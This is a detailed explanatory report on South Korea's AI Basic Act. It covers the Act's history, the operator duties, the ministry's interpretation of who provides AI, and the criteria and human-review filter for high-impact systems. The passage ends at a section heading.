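# High-impact AI and human oversight duties under South Korea's AI Basic Act

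## The AI Basic Act and the rules made under it

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, enables the state to build up a domestic AI industry and places duties on businesses that provide certain kinds of AI. Providers of "high-impact" AI have the most duties. These systems may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and they operate in areas listed in the Act, from nuclear facilities and drinking water to hiring and lending. The Ministry of Science and ICT ("the ministry") administers the Act.

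English texts use several names for the law. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "Framework Act" to follow Korean translation guidelines, though "Basic Act" is more literal, according to its translator's note. The Act's purpose clause names human rights and dignity and national competitiveness in the same sentence.

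Lawmakers say that 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an overview by Lee (2026) for the Stimson Center. That share looks smaller in the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), where 17 of the 46 articles are in the chapter on technology and industry. Most of the others deal with definitions, committees, ethics and penalties. The regulatory core is still small, with six articles (31 to 36) that set out what businesses must do.

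Much of the information available in English about how those six articles were made comes from Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, a law review article by a professor at Seoul National University. Park advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European Union, and he belongs to the Strategy Committee, the presidential council that coordinates AI policy across ministries and has since told the ministry to amend the Act. His dates and documents are solid, but his account of the ministry's motives comes from someone who argued against its position.

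### Three sets of duties

Article 31 covers transparency. A business that offers a product or service based on generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance and must label generated output as generated. Stricter rules apply to images, sound and video that people could mistake for real. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a briefing for American exporters, the International Trade Administration expects these requirements to be the most immediate compliance issue for foreign companies.

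Article 32 sets safety duties for frontier AI systems, those trained using a cumulative total of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Lee gives this figure as a rate per second, but it is a total over the whole of training. The decree adds that the system must use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold and only a few American ones seemed likely to have passed it.

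Articles 33 to 35 set the rules for high-impact AI. A business must first check whether its system is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm this. If it is, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, a plan for protecting users, human management and oversight, and documents showing that these measures were carried out. Under Article 35, businesses should try to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights beforehand. Whether a system is high-impact depends on its use, so a small program that scores loan applications can qualify even if a far larger model that writes advertising copy does not. A single system can also fall under more than one of the Act's sets of rules.

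All these duties fall on AI business operators. This category covers development operators, which develop AI and provide it to others, and utilization operators, which provide products or services using AI supplied by a development operator. A user is whoever receives an AI product or service. An affected person is someone whose life, safety or rights a system affects, whether or not they use it. The ministry counts a company that buys AI for its own work as a user, and much of the debate about the Act depends on that reading.

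### From statute to guideline

Article 34 fits on half a page, and readers must consult three layers below it to learn what a risk management plan must contain. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts on the September 2025 drafts, lists these layers in order as the enforcement decree, ministerial notices, and guidelines.

The human oversight duty becomes more detailed at each level of the rules. The Act, in a single line, requires operators to assign human management and oversight of high-impact AI. The draft decree that Baker Botts describes adds that the operator must name a responsible manager and publish contact details. The draft notice divides the duty into a development stage and an operation stage. The guideline then splits those stages into four items: standards for human involvement, methods of involvement, regular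 inspections, and education and training.

The Act and its enforcement decree are legally binding. The President signed the decree, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The guidelines do not bind operators or, as Park points out, courts.

The legal force of the notice on operator duties is less clear. Article 34(1) requires operators to take the listed measures in accordance with the decree. Under Article 34(2), the minister publishes the details of those measures but only "may recommend" that operators comply with them. On that wording, an operator with no risk management plan breaches the Act, but it is not clear that an operator whose plan departs from the notice does. Under Article 32, by contrast, the minister determines how operators of the largest systems are to carry out their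 duties.

Five guidelines accompany the Act. The ministry assigned the drafting to its agencies, supported by a task force of about 80 experts. Park lists the assignments.

| Guideline | Articles | Agency that drafted it |
|---|---|---|
| Determination of high-impact AI | 33 | National Information Society Agency |
| Duties of high-impact AI operators | 34 | Telecommunications Technology Association |
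| Impact assessment | 35 | Korea Information Society Development Institute |
| Transparency | 31 | Telecommunications Technology Association |
| Safety of the largest systems | 32 | AI Safety Institute |

Whether a particular hiring tool is high-impact, and what counts as adequate oversight of it, is mostly addressed in the guidelines, which have the least legal force. That suits a ministry that wants to adjust quickly. Park's central criticism is that the ministry used the lower-level rules to change what the Act does, reducing the range of businesses it covers without asking the National Assembly to amend it. A business that relies on a guideline therefore risks that a court may read the statute differently or that the ministry may rewrite the guideline. 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026) reported that the government had already begun revising the criteria for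 high-impact AI in September 2026, with the stated aim of reducing confusion among businesses.

### How the Act came about

The government put an AI statute on its agenda in its National AI Strategy of December 2019, and the National Information Society Agency prepared a draft. Park's account of the bills starts in July 2021, when 23 lawmakers introduced a bill to promote AI and create a foundation for trust. Eleven bills followed the ministry's drafting in that Assembly. The ministry's account starts with a July 2020 bill, according to 박's report on its statement for the news site MyDaily. A subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023, but it then stalled.

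The obstacle was a principle known as "allow first, regulate later". Companies could bring AI products to market freely, and the state would restrict them only if a reason arose later. The 2019 strategy had already adopted this principle as its basic direction, and the ministry wanted the Act to declare it. In March 2023, civil society groups attacked the bill as serving only the industry. That August, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle and introducing a human rights impact assessment. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

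Lawmakers in the next Assembly filed 19 new bills, which the science and ICT committee merged on 26 November 2024. The merged bill dropped the principle and kept the assessment, but operators need only make efforts to carry it out. The committee also replaced "high-risk AI", the EU's term, with "high-impact AI". Park traces the new term to a Canadian bill, which lapsed when Canada's parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. The change was smaller than it sounds, since the definition still covers systems that may pose a risk to life, safety or rights.

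At the last committee stage, on 17 December 2024, the chairman argued for passing the bill at once and amending any unfinished parts later. The plenary passed it on 26 December. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, with effect from 22 January 2026.

Calls for delay came almost immediately. In April 2025 Hwang Jeonga, a former scientist on the science and ICT committee, introduced a bill to postpone enforcement by three years. The bill failed to win support in the committee, and in July the ministry denied reports that it had decided on a deferral. The Human Rights Commission also opposed postponement. The Strategy Committee considered recommending one but decided it was impractical because it would have needed the Assembly's agreement. It chose instead what it called a second-best approach of letting the Act take effect and fixing it later.

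The decree ran late. According to Lee, the ministry promised a draft by the end of June 2025 but produced it in September. The formal 40-day notice period opened on 12 November, and the President signed the final text the day before the Act took effect. Businesses therefore had about a day's notice of the final decree, compared with a year for the Act itself. In a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey of 101 Korean AI startups, 98 percent did not feel ready. The sample is small and the rules were still in draft, so the figure is weak evidence of how hard compliance is, but it is consistent with the Strategy Committee's complaint that developers should have had time to prepare once the text was final.

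### The text as it now stands

The AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that the Act had been in force for half a year on 21 July, and that follow-up provisions began that day. Some reports wrongly date the Act's entry into force to July 2026. 新浪网's *韩国实施全球首部《AI基本法》！生成式AI透明度、水印等迎来新规* (2026), for example, gives 22 July as the start date for the whole Act, a six-month error that probably stems from an amendment.

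The Assembly passed the amending law, Act No. 21311, on 30 December 2025, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a Korean law firm's client note, though DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* puts the vote a day later. Part of it, including the reorganisation of the Strategy Committee, took effect with the Act in January. The rest took effect in July, a week after the government approved a revised decree on the 14th (MLex, *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*, 2026). Nearly all the July provisions promote AI. Public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy, people who struggle to use AI can get help with the cost, and universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with state support.

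None of this alters the operator duties in Article 34, but there is one link to the high-impact rules, through Article 35. In Park's translation, that article requires an impact assessment to reflect the characteristics of groups vulnerable with respect to AI. The draft decree that Shin & Kim summarise widened those groups to include jobseekers, women returning from career breaks, farmers, and employees of small firms outside the capital region, so a company assessing a recruitment system has reason to look at that list.

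이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, reported for the news agency Newspim that another amendment passed in October 2026. It obliges publicly funded projects to share their AI training data through a national hub. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine more amending bills that lawmakers filed between 22 June and 3 August. One would add AI that assigns work and manages staff to the high-impact areas. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reported for ZDNet Korea that the Strategy Committee decided on 6 November that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before it writes new ones, except in defence and security, which lie outside the Act and will get separate legislation.

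### Why Korea went before the European Union

The EU's AI Act dates from June 2024, half a year before the Korean vote. Korean lawmakers used it as their model but made the duties lighter and left out its list of prohibited practices. Korea's rules for high-impact AI are already in operation, unlike the EU's equivalent rules for high-risk AI.

Part of the reason is that the EU phased in its Act over several years, while Korea gave every set of duties the same starting date. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. Its high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

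The EU and Korea also responded differently to the complaint that businesses were not ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties by up to 16 months. The resulting amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Overviews written before the amendment, including Lee's, give the old dates. Korea kept its date but softened the law's initial effect through exemptions in the decree, narrow criteria in the guidelines, and a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry holds back fines and most investigations.

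Park thinks speed was the ministry's overriding aim throughout, and that lawmakers wanted credit for an early AI law. The public record partly supports this view, since two successive science ministers pressed the Assembly in 2024 to pass the bill quickly. He also concedes that there was a less selfish motive, because the Korean public and press harshly criticize governments that have no law in place when an accident happens.

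The ministry's impact assessment guideline provides for its own revision once the EU issues a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, so that the two will be compatible. Because Korea's guideline came first, operators who follow it now may have to redo the work. Park would like the ministry to replace the operator duties with international industry standards. He cites the EU's standards for high-risk systems as an example of how standards can replace rigid rules, but they were still unfinished when he wrote.

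## Who must comply and whom the duties protect

Whether a system is high-impact depends on how it is used, but the duties fall on whoever provides it. An employer that screens applicants with software it bought is using high-impact AI, but in the ministry's view it has no operator duties because it doesn't provide AI to anyone.

### The four definitions

Under Article 2(7), a company, association, individual, government agency or public institution is an AI business operator if it does business related to the AI industry and is a development or utilization operator. To be either kind of operator, it must provide AI itself or a product or service that uses it. Articles 2(8) and 2(9) define users and affected persons separately.

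In the translation Park gives, Articles 33, 34 and 35 each apply to an operator "when providing" AI or products and services that use it. A business that provides none of these has no duties under those articles, both because it is not an operator and because the event that triggers the duties never happens.

The lawyer Lee Geun-woo (2026) warns in *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* that the Korean term for a utilization operator sounds like a company that uses AI, but in law means one that builds a service on someone else's AI and offers it to others. According to Park, readers of the Act at first took the term to mean roughly what the EU calls a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The ministry's guidelines ruled out that reading.

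### How the ministry reads "provide"

The ministry interprets the term "utilization operator" in its determination guideline, a non-binding document on which systems are high-impact. According to Park's summary, the term covers businesses that deliver products with an AI function for users or offer users a service that uses AI. It excludes businesses that use AI internally to develop what they sell and businesses that sell the results of using AI.

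Lee Geun-woo illustrates the distinction between users and operators with a company that puts AI-generated effects into a film. The company is a user of AI because its audience receives only the film. If it opens a chatbot that customers can question directly, it becomes a utilization operator. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a colleague at the law firm Yoon & Yang, draws the same distinction in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. An online shop that connects a language model to its customer service chat is an operator. A firm does not become one merely because its staff summarise internal documents with AI, though it still has to deal with privacy, copyright and trade secrets.

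The oven comparison works well for films and bread but less well for hiring, because a job applicant may lose a job over a score, while a film's audience faces no comparable risk from the effects software. Lee Geun-woo partly accepts this point. A company that buys a hiring tool and uses it only in-house is usually a user, and the decree may also excuse it from the transparency duties for internal use. The applicant is still an affected person under the Act, and Lee cautions that a company without operator duties can still have other responsibilities.

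According to Park, the ministry chose this reading because it worried about placing a new burden on every industry. That worry is reasonable for generative AI, because the same definition of operator governs the notice and labelling rules in Article 31, and a wide reading might have covered any company that drafts its brochures with a chatbot. It is a weaker reason for narrowing the high-impact duties, which apply only in the listed areas. A wider reading there would have added employers that screen applicants with AI, lenders, hospitals and similar bodies, but would not have covered most office use of AI.

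A utilization operator can also become a development operator if it significantly changes what a system does, according to Lee Geun-woo's explanation of the determination guideline. A company that only tunes a bought system to perform better stays a utilization operator. The factors are whether the original developer could have foreseen the change, whether the system has a different purpose, and whether its structure and functions are different. A company that adds prompts and a search of company documents to a general-purpose model probably remains a utilization operator, but one that trains the model further on its own data until it can screen loans probably becomes a development operator. A company that commissions a system from a contractor may also count as its developer if it effectively controls the design.

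On Lee's account, the guideline treats a company that changes a system's purpose as a developer, so Park seems to overstate his case when he writes that neither the Act nor the guidelines explain who takes over the duties after such a change. Businesses still want a firmer rule. The Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby for large companies, sent the ministry 19 requests in October 2026, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (박, 2026) in the newspaper Busan Ilbo. One was that a company that turns an ordinary office tool into a high-impact service should itself have the duty to manage the risks.

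### One hiring tool, four parties

Park compares the Korean and European laws using one example. Company A develops an AI hiring tool. Company B, a startup, resells it without changing it. Company C uses it to recruit staff, and D applies for a job at Company C.

| Party | Status under the Korean Act, as the ministry reads it | Status under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A, develops the tool | Development operator, and probably also utilization operator; owes the operator duties | Provider; owes the main high-risk duties |
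| B, resells it | Utilization operator; owes the operator duties | Distributor; owes lighter duties, such as checking for the CE conformity mark |
| C, hires with it | User; owes nothing, and A and B must protect it | Deployer; owes high-risk duties of its own |
| D, applies for a job | Affected person; outside the duties to protect and inform users | Affected person, whom A and C must protect |

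A's exact status is uncertain even in Park's article, which classifies A as both a development operator and a utilization operator in the text but only as a development operator in a table. This matters because the ministry assigns some tasks, including the impact assessment, only to utilization operators.

The duties guideline, which explains how to carry out the operator duties, shows how far the burden has moved up the supply chain. Park reproduces the guideline's 23-item checklist and marks who must do each item. Seventeen items apply to both kinds of operator, four only to development operators and two only to utilization operators. B therefore has 19 items to complete even though it only resells the tool, while C, which decides which applicants to reject, has none.

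The EU divides these duties differently. B would mainly check that the tool carries the right mark, refuse to sell it if it does not comply, and cooperate with the authorities. C would have to oversee the tool while using it and tell people when the tool helps make decisions about them. The EU's rules for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so this comparison covers only how the laws are designed, and D cannot yet rely on the EU rules either.

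Article 35 is the one part of the Korean Act that offers D some protection. It concerns the fundamental rights of people in general, whether or not they are users, so an assessment should consider D's rights. But operators need only make efforts to carry out an assessment, and the ministry gives the task to utilization operators. B would have to assess how the tool affects applicants it will never meet, at companies that may not yet have bought it. Park calls such assessments imaginary.

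### Objections to the reading

Park's main objection is that the law now protects the wrong people. A hospital, employer, nuclear plant operator or railway company that buys AI is a user, and the vendor must inform and protect it. The vendor has no equivalent statutory duty to the patients, job applicants, neighbours and passengers, who are classed as affected persons. Park compares AI with pollution because both can affect people who have no contract with the vendor, and environmental law protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, whether or not they bought it.

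He also doubts that buyers like C need this help. Regulators have good reason to protect telephone subscribers, because telephone companies have power over them. A startup selling hiring software usually has no such power over a large employer, and the two can settle compensation in their contract. Yet the duties guideline includes an item on compensating users after an incident, and the ministry counts the employer among those users. Park suspects that the ministry's history played a part, because its AI policy division descends from the old telecommunications regulator.

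This problem comes from the Act as well as the ministry's reading of it, because the National Assembly chose the word "user" in Articles 31 and 34. If the ministry reversed its reading and declared C a utilization operator, C would have to manage risks and assign people to oversee the tool. But C would still owe notice and a protection plan only to its users. D might not be a user, because D receives no AI product from C, so protecting D fully would require an amendment.

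The ministry has tried to close part of the gap through the duties guideline. When the AI does not directly affect the user, the guideline recommends that operators design their user protection plan with affected persons in mind. C is such a user, so A and B should consider D. The guideline also recommends that developers try to assess how well a system protects the rights of affected persons, and that they gather those persons' opinions every three or six months. Park objects that these recommendations have no basis in the statute. A also has no obvious way to carry them out, because it does not know who the applicants are. If A had published its model openly for anyone to download, it might not even know who the employers are. Developers face the same difficulty with human oversight, which they must help provide in workplaces they do not control.

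### Could a court read the Act differently?

Park believes that C would be a utilization operator and that developers and resellers would not. The guidelines do not bind courts, and he argues that the natural meaning of "utilization operator", with its emphasis on using AI, fits C far better than A or B. He also argues that the National Assembly most likely had deployers in mind, because it modelled the Act on the EU's, which puts duties on deployers.

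The textual half of this argument is weaker than he makes it sound. The definition requires a utilization operator both to use AI and to provide AI products or services, and an employer provides neither products nor services of this kind. C also easily fits the definition of a user, since it received an AI product from B. The argument from purpose is better, because the Act lists hiring and lending among its high-impact areas and it would be odd for lawmakers to leave out the businesses that make those decisions. But lawmakers deliberately made the Act lighter than its European model, and a court could see the omission of deployers as part of that choice. A company in C's position would be unwise to treat the ministry's reading as settled law, though the text supports a respectable defence.

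Four civil society groups have pressed for wider protection since the bill stage. They are Minbyun (an association of lawyers), the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. Park reports that they want rules modelled on the EU's, including a list of banned practices. In September 2025 they responded to the draft decree and guidelines by demanding that the government protect citizens whom AI puts at risk. The day after the Act took effect, they accused the government of ignoring people's safety and rights. The National Human Rights Commission has largely agreed with the groups, and in December 2025 it recommended that the ministry strengthen the draft decree to protect human dignity and other rights.

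These critics share Park's complaint about affected persons but not his remedy. Park wants C to tell applicants that it uses AI, but he would remove most other duties that arise while a system is in use and leave those risks to sector laws. He would also limit compulsory impact assessments to public bodies at first. D would therefore have to rely mainly on other laws for protection from the hiring tool.

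### The bank that builds its own model

In the hiring example, A and B owe duties. At a policy seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a different case, in which possibly no one does (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

A bank that screens loan applications with its own AI could argue that it is not a development operator, because it develops AI but does not provide it, and not a utilization operator, because it provides customers with loans, not AI. If both arguments succeed, the bank has no operator duties under the Act and need not tell applicants that an AI screened them. Kang considers the lack of notice serious in itself, because people who do not know that AI was involved cannot easily challenge the result or seek a remedy.

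Kang used the example to show that the wording allows this interpretation, which Kang did not endorse, and to argue that the government should define operators more clearly to prevent it. Lee Geun-woo, in a column published the same day, took a different view of similar facts, writing that a company may be a development operator for a screening model it has trained itself. That conclusion fits the purpose of the Act better, but it is hard to reconcile with the first question in Lee's column, which is whether the company provides an AI product or service to anyone outside. The test for modified systems helps decide which kind of operator a company is, but it may never apply to a bank that provides no AI.

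If the bank's argument is right, nobody has the operator duties for a scoring system that a bank builds itself, whereas the vendor has them if the bank buys the same system. The Act would then favor banks that build their own systems, and large lenders are the most likely to have the staff and data to do that.

Industry is also unhappy with the uncertainty, and the Federation of Korean Industries put in-house AI first among its requests. More companies now build AI for their own staff and share it with affiliates, 박 reported, and the Act has no clear test for whether this makes them operators. Sharing within a corporate group is especially unclear because each affiliate is a separate legal person, so the parent could appear to be providing AI to outsiders. The federation wants the ministry to treat such sharing as internal use if the group meets security and management conditions. Its request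 to separate in-house AI from commercial services covers only systems that are not high-impact, so the federation did not ask for an exemption that would cover Kang's bank.

### The Strategy Committee's instruction to amend the Act

The Strategy Committee published a draft of its national AI action plan in December 2025 and the final version on 25 February 2026. In item 34, which deals with the AI Basic Act, the committee found that the Act's regulatory provisions and the proposed rules under it lacked clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries' laws. It gave the ministry two lists of tasks, which Park sets out.

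The first list covers changes the ministry can make to the decree, notices and guidelines without the National Assembly. The ministry should divide "users" into groups according to how they use AI, relieve utilization operators of some duties that arise while a system is in use, and specify who is responsible after a major modification. It should also state that general-purpose models are not in themselves high-impact AI.

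The changes on the second list require amending the Act. The ministry should replace "user" with "affected person" as the person the law protects, and divide obligations clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. It should also define how far a developer's responsibility extends once others have its system, and improve the transparency rules. In the hiring example, D would become the protected person and C would have its own legal role. The instruction does not specify how heavy C's duties should be.

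By Park's own account, draft amendments from the academic subcommittee he chaired served as the prototype for Item 34, so it should not count as independent confirmation of his criticisms. But others have asked for a clearer division of roles. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other American companies, asked for better definitions of users and operators in 2021, and in October 2025 it urged the government to avoid ambiguity over what developers and deployers must each do.

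In late March 2026, the ministry set up a study group on the AI Basic Act with about 50 members and separate panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society. 이 (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea (*AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*) that a smaller group began turning the discussions into draft articles in September. The National Information Society Agency, which drafted the guideline containing the current reading of "provide", runs the work. An agency official said the group might write two or more versions of an article on the most divisive points. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

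The definitions were still in place when Kang spoke in mid-November. A bill by the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo, one of those 안 listed in August, would have developers add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content and utilization operators add marks that people can see. This would divide the labelling duty between the two existing kinds of operator without bringing in deployers. The Strategy Committee decided in November to amend existing laws before writing new ones, which favours a revision of the Act but does not settle what the revision will contain.

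### Foreign operators

Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act applies to foreign companies whose AI systems may affect users in Korea. If A were an American company selling its hiring tool to a Korean employer, it would owe the same operator duties as a Korean developer. A foreign employer that recruits in Korea with a tool it has bought would be in C's position. Under the ministry's interpretation, it does not provide AI, so the Act's application to foreign companies makes no difference to it.

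Under Article 36, some foreign operators without an address in Korea must appoint a local representative to deal with the government on their behalf. They must do so in writing and report the appointment to the ministry. The decree sets four thresholds, and Park notes that meeting any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous financial year (about $670 million at 1,500 won to the dollar)
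- revenue from AI of at least 10 billion won in the previous financial year (about $6.7 million)
- an average of at least 1 million users in Korea between October and December of the previous year
- a previous administrative fine under the Act

Eichen lists only the first three and describes the third as a count of daily users. The fourth will have little effect during the grace period, while the ministry refrains from imposing fines.

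The first three thresholds measure a company's size, not what its AI does. A foreign company with a popular chatbot may need a representative in Korea even if nobody uses the chatbot for anything high-impact. A small foreign vendor that sells a hiring tool to a few Korean employers owes all the operator duties but may fall below every threshold. The ministry would then have no representative in Korea to contact.

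## Which AI systems count as high-impact

A company that provides AI has the operator duties only if its system is high-impact. The Act's list of areas is broad, ranging from nuclear reactors to school marks, but the ministry expects very few systems to qualify, mostly because its determination guideline usually excludes any system whose output a person can review and change.

### The two-part test in Article 2

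Under Article 2(4), an AI system is high-impact only if it meets two conditions. Its use must fall within one of ten listed areas (the area test), and it must have the potential to significantly affect or endanger people's life, physical safety or fundamental rights (the severity test).

English versions of the severity test differ. CSET's translation covers systems with "the potential to significantly impact" life, safety or rights. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's note on the draft determination guideline, uses "likely to have a significant impact on, or pose risks to". The Korean wording in the ministry's duties guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, also lists danger as an alternative to significant impact, which CSET's version omits. But it requires only grounds for concern, a lower bar than "likely".

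In the Korean sentence, "significant" modifies "effect" but not "danger", so a strict reader could argue that any real danger to life, however small, is enough to make a system high-impact. The ministry's draft guideline required both the effect and the danger to be significant. This reading is narrower than the grammar requires, but it is sensible because almost any machine in a power station poses some danger.

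The area depends on what the AI does, not on the company's industry. In an August 2026 column on the term "high-impact AI", Lee Geun-woo gives the example of a car parts manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI. The tool is in the hiring area, although under the ministry's reading of "provide", the duties would fall on whoever sold it.

The product must also be an AI system under the Act, meaning it infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy and adaptability. A spreadsheet that applies fixed lending rules probably does not qualify, even if the rules are harsh.

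The government can use a presidential decree, without a vote in the Assembly, to add areas that have a significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. The duties guideline, which reproduces the decree's rules on operators, still lists only the original ten. Removing an area would take an amendment to the Act.

### The ten areas

The determination guideline gives criteria for each area, with examples of systems that are and are not high-impact. The ministry released it on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). In this table, the hiring examples come from Lee Geun-woo and the self-driving car example comes from the ministry. The other examples are inferences from the Act and the two tests, not the ministry's rulings.

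| Area | Uses that the Act covers | Probably high-impact | Probably not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Supply of energy | A system that cuts and restores power on the grid by itself | A chatbot that explains electricity bills |
| Drinking water | Production processes | A system that sets chlorine doses at a treatment plant | A tool that plans the plant's office cleaning |
| Health services | Systems for providing and using health care | A program that decides which emergency patients doctors see first | Appointment reminders |
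| Medical devices | Development and use of devices, including digital ones | Software that sets and delivers insulin doses | Software that tracks where a hospital stores its devices |
| Nuclear facilities | Safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities | A system that controls reactor cooling | A booking system for visitors' tours |
| Biometric data | Analysis of faces, fingerprints and similar data for criminal investigation or arrest | Face matching that picks out a suspect for arrest | Face recognition that unlocks an office door |
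| Hiring and lending | Judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations | A tool that scores and ranks job applicants | A spelling checker for CVs |
| Transport | Major operation and management of vehicles, facilities and systems | A Level 4 self-driving car | A car's music recommendations |
| Public services | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public | A system that refuses benefit claims | A search tool for an agency's phone directory |
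| School assessment | Assessment of pupils up to secondary school | A system that sets final marks | A practice quiz that does not count towards a mark |

In energy, water, nuclear sites and transport, whether an AI system is high-impact depends mainly on whether it controls something that can hurt people. The Energy Act defines energy as fuel, heat and electricity, so gas networks and district heating count along with the power grid. An AI system used in energy might not meet the severity test if its worst failure is a short local outage. An accident at a nuclear plant would be so serious that even a small chance of error should be enough to make the AI high-impact.

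The drinking water item covers both tap water and bottled spring water, but only their production. A system that manages the pipes between the treatment plant and people's homes is arguably outside it, although contamination there could harm just as many people. The transport item includes ships, aircraft, roads, ports and airports. It is limited to "major operations", which include braking and signalling but not seat heating, so applying the area test already settles part of the severity question.

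Health care appears twice in the Act's list of high-impact areas, under health services and under medical devices. Software that reads scans is usually a medical device, while a program that sorts emergency patients could count under health services even if medical device law does not cover it. Doctors in hospitals normally check the findings of scan-reading software, so the guideline's filter for human review would exclude much of it from the high-impact category. Complying with certain other laws can count as complying with the operator duties.

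Whether the biometric item applies depends on the system's purpose. It covers a face-matching program when detectives use it to find a suspect, but not when an employer uses the same program to control entry to a building. It also does not cover an airport's checks of travellers' faces, because these are not criminal investigations, though a border authority's decision to refuse entry might count under public services.

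Public services are probably the broadest area after hiring and lending. The Act gives two examples, checking whether people qualify and collecting costs. A wrongly refused disability benefit and a wrongly calculated library fine are both public decisions, so which systems count as high-impact here depends mostly on the severity test.

The item on school assessment covers education only up to secondary school. A university that uses AI to mark exams or select students is outside that item, but its decisions could still come under the wording that covers hiring and lending, which Lee Geun-woo considers the most open-ended in the list. It refers to judgments "such as" employment and loan assessments, so those two are only examples.

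### How the guideline measures severity

In the draft that Bae, Kim & Lee summarise, severity depends on the nature of the right or interest at stake and on how much the AI increases the risk to it. Companies must consider the system's purpose, functions and context of use. The ministry recommended measuring the risk but warned against relying entirely on indicators. It also told companies to consider positive effects and social acceptability.

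Lee Geun-woo, writing after the guideline took effect, lists more specific factors: how extensive, serious and frequent the risk is, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how far people are really involved. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea* (2026), a legal checklist, adds whether the harm can be reversed, which is useful for hiring and lending because a bank can reconsider a loan it refused, while an employer can rarely reopen a job it has filled.

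The reference to positive effects is hard to reconcile with the statute. Article 2's test is whether a system may seriously affect or endanger people, and it does not mention benefits. A cancer-screening system may save many lives and still endanger the patients whose tumours it misses, and the duties exist partly to manage that danger. If a company could offset the danger against the benefits, the most useful systems would be the easiest to exempt from the duties.

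The draft also leaves unclear what baseline to use when judging whether AI "heightens" a risk. If AI does so only when it performs worse than the person it replaces, a self-driving car that crashes less often than human drivers would not count as high-impact. Yet self-driving cars are the ministry's clearest example. The ministry must therefore be using a test other than comparison with human performance, perhaps the risk that remains when nobody is there to correct the machine.

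### When a person can change the output

Human review matters more than any other factor in the guideline. If someone can review and change a system's output, the system usually falls outside the high-impact class. This makes sense for slow decisions with a competent reviewer. For example, an engineer who checks a proposed chlorine dose can catch a mistake before anyone drinks the water.

The Act's definition of high-impact AI does not exclude systems whose outputs a person reviews. The Act defines an AI system as one that may produce recommendations, which a person can decline, as well as decisions. In the Personal Information Protection Act, the Assembly gave people rights over decisions made by "fully automated" systems, but it put no comparable phrase in the AI Basic Act's definition of high-impact AI. Human review can still be relevant to severity, because a good reviewer makes harm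 less likely. A court could accept review as one factor and still reject a near-automatic exclusion for reviewed systems.

#### How much influence is too much

Lee Geun-woo compares two hiring tools. One corrects spelling in CVs and only helps the people who read them. The other scores and ranks applicants, and in effect chooses who is rejected. Most real systems lie between these. At the November 2026 seminar that 김 reported on, Kang Ji-won raised the typical case, in which a member of staff consults an AI's score of a job applicant or borrower before deciding. Kang said that the score's effect on the result must then be assessed, and that the standard for assessing it needs to be clearer.

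Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a tool ranks them, and recruiters read the top 100 applications. The recruiters can change any ranking, but the tool has eliminated 900 people whose applications nobody read. For those applicants, the only human decision was to trust the tool. This system counts as high-impact if the guideline's test is whether a person actually considered each applicant, but not if the test is whether a person could have changed the output.

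To gauge the AI's influence, companies could have staff assess a sample of files without seeing the score, then compare those decisions with the ones staff make when they see it. If the decisions differ a great deal, the AI has a large influence, regardless of who signs the final approval. This comparison would be more informative than counting how often staff depart from the score, because a loan officer who overrules two scores in a hundred may be accepting the rest without scrutiny, or may have checked every file and found the other scores sound.

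#### Nominal reviewers

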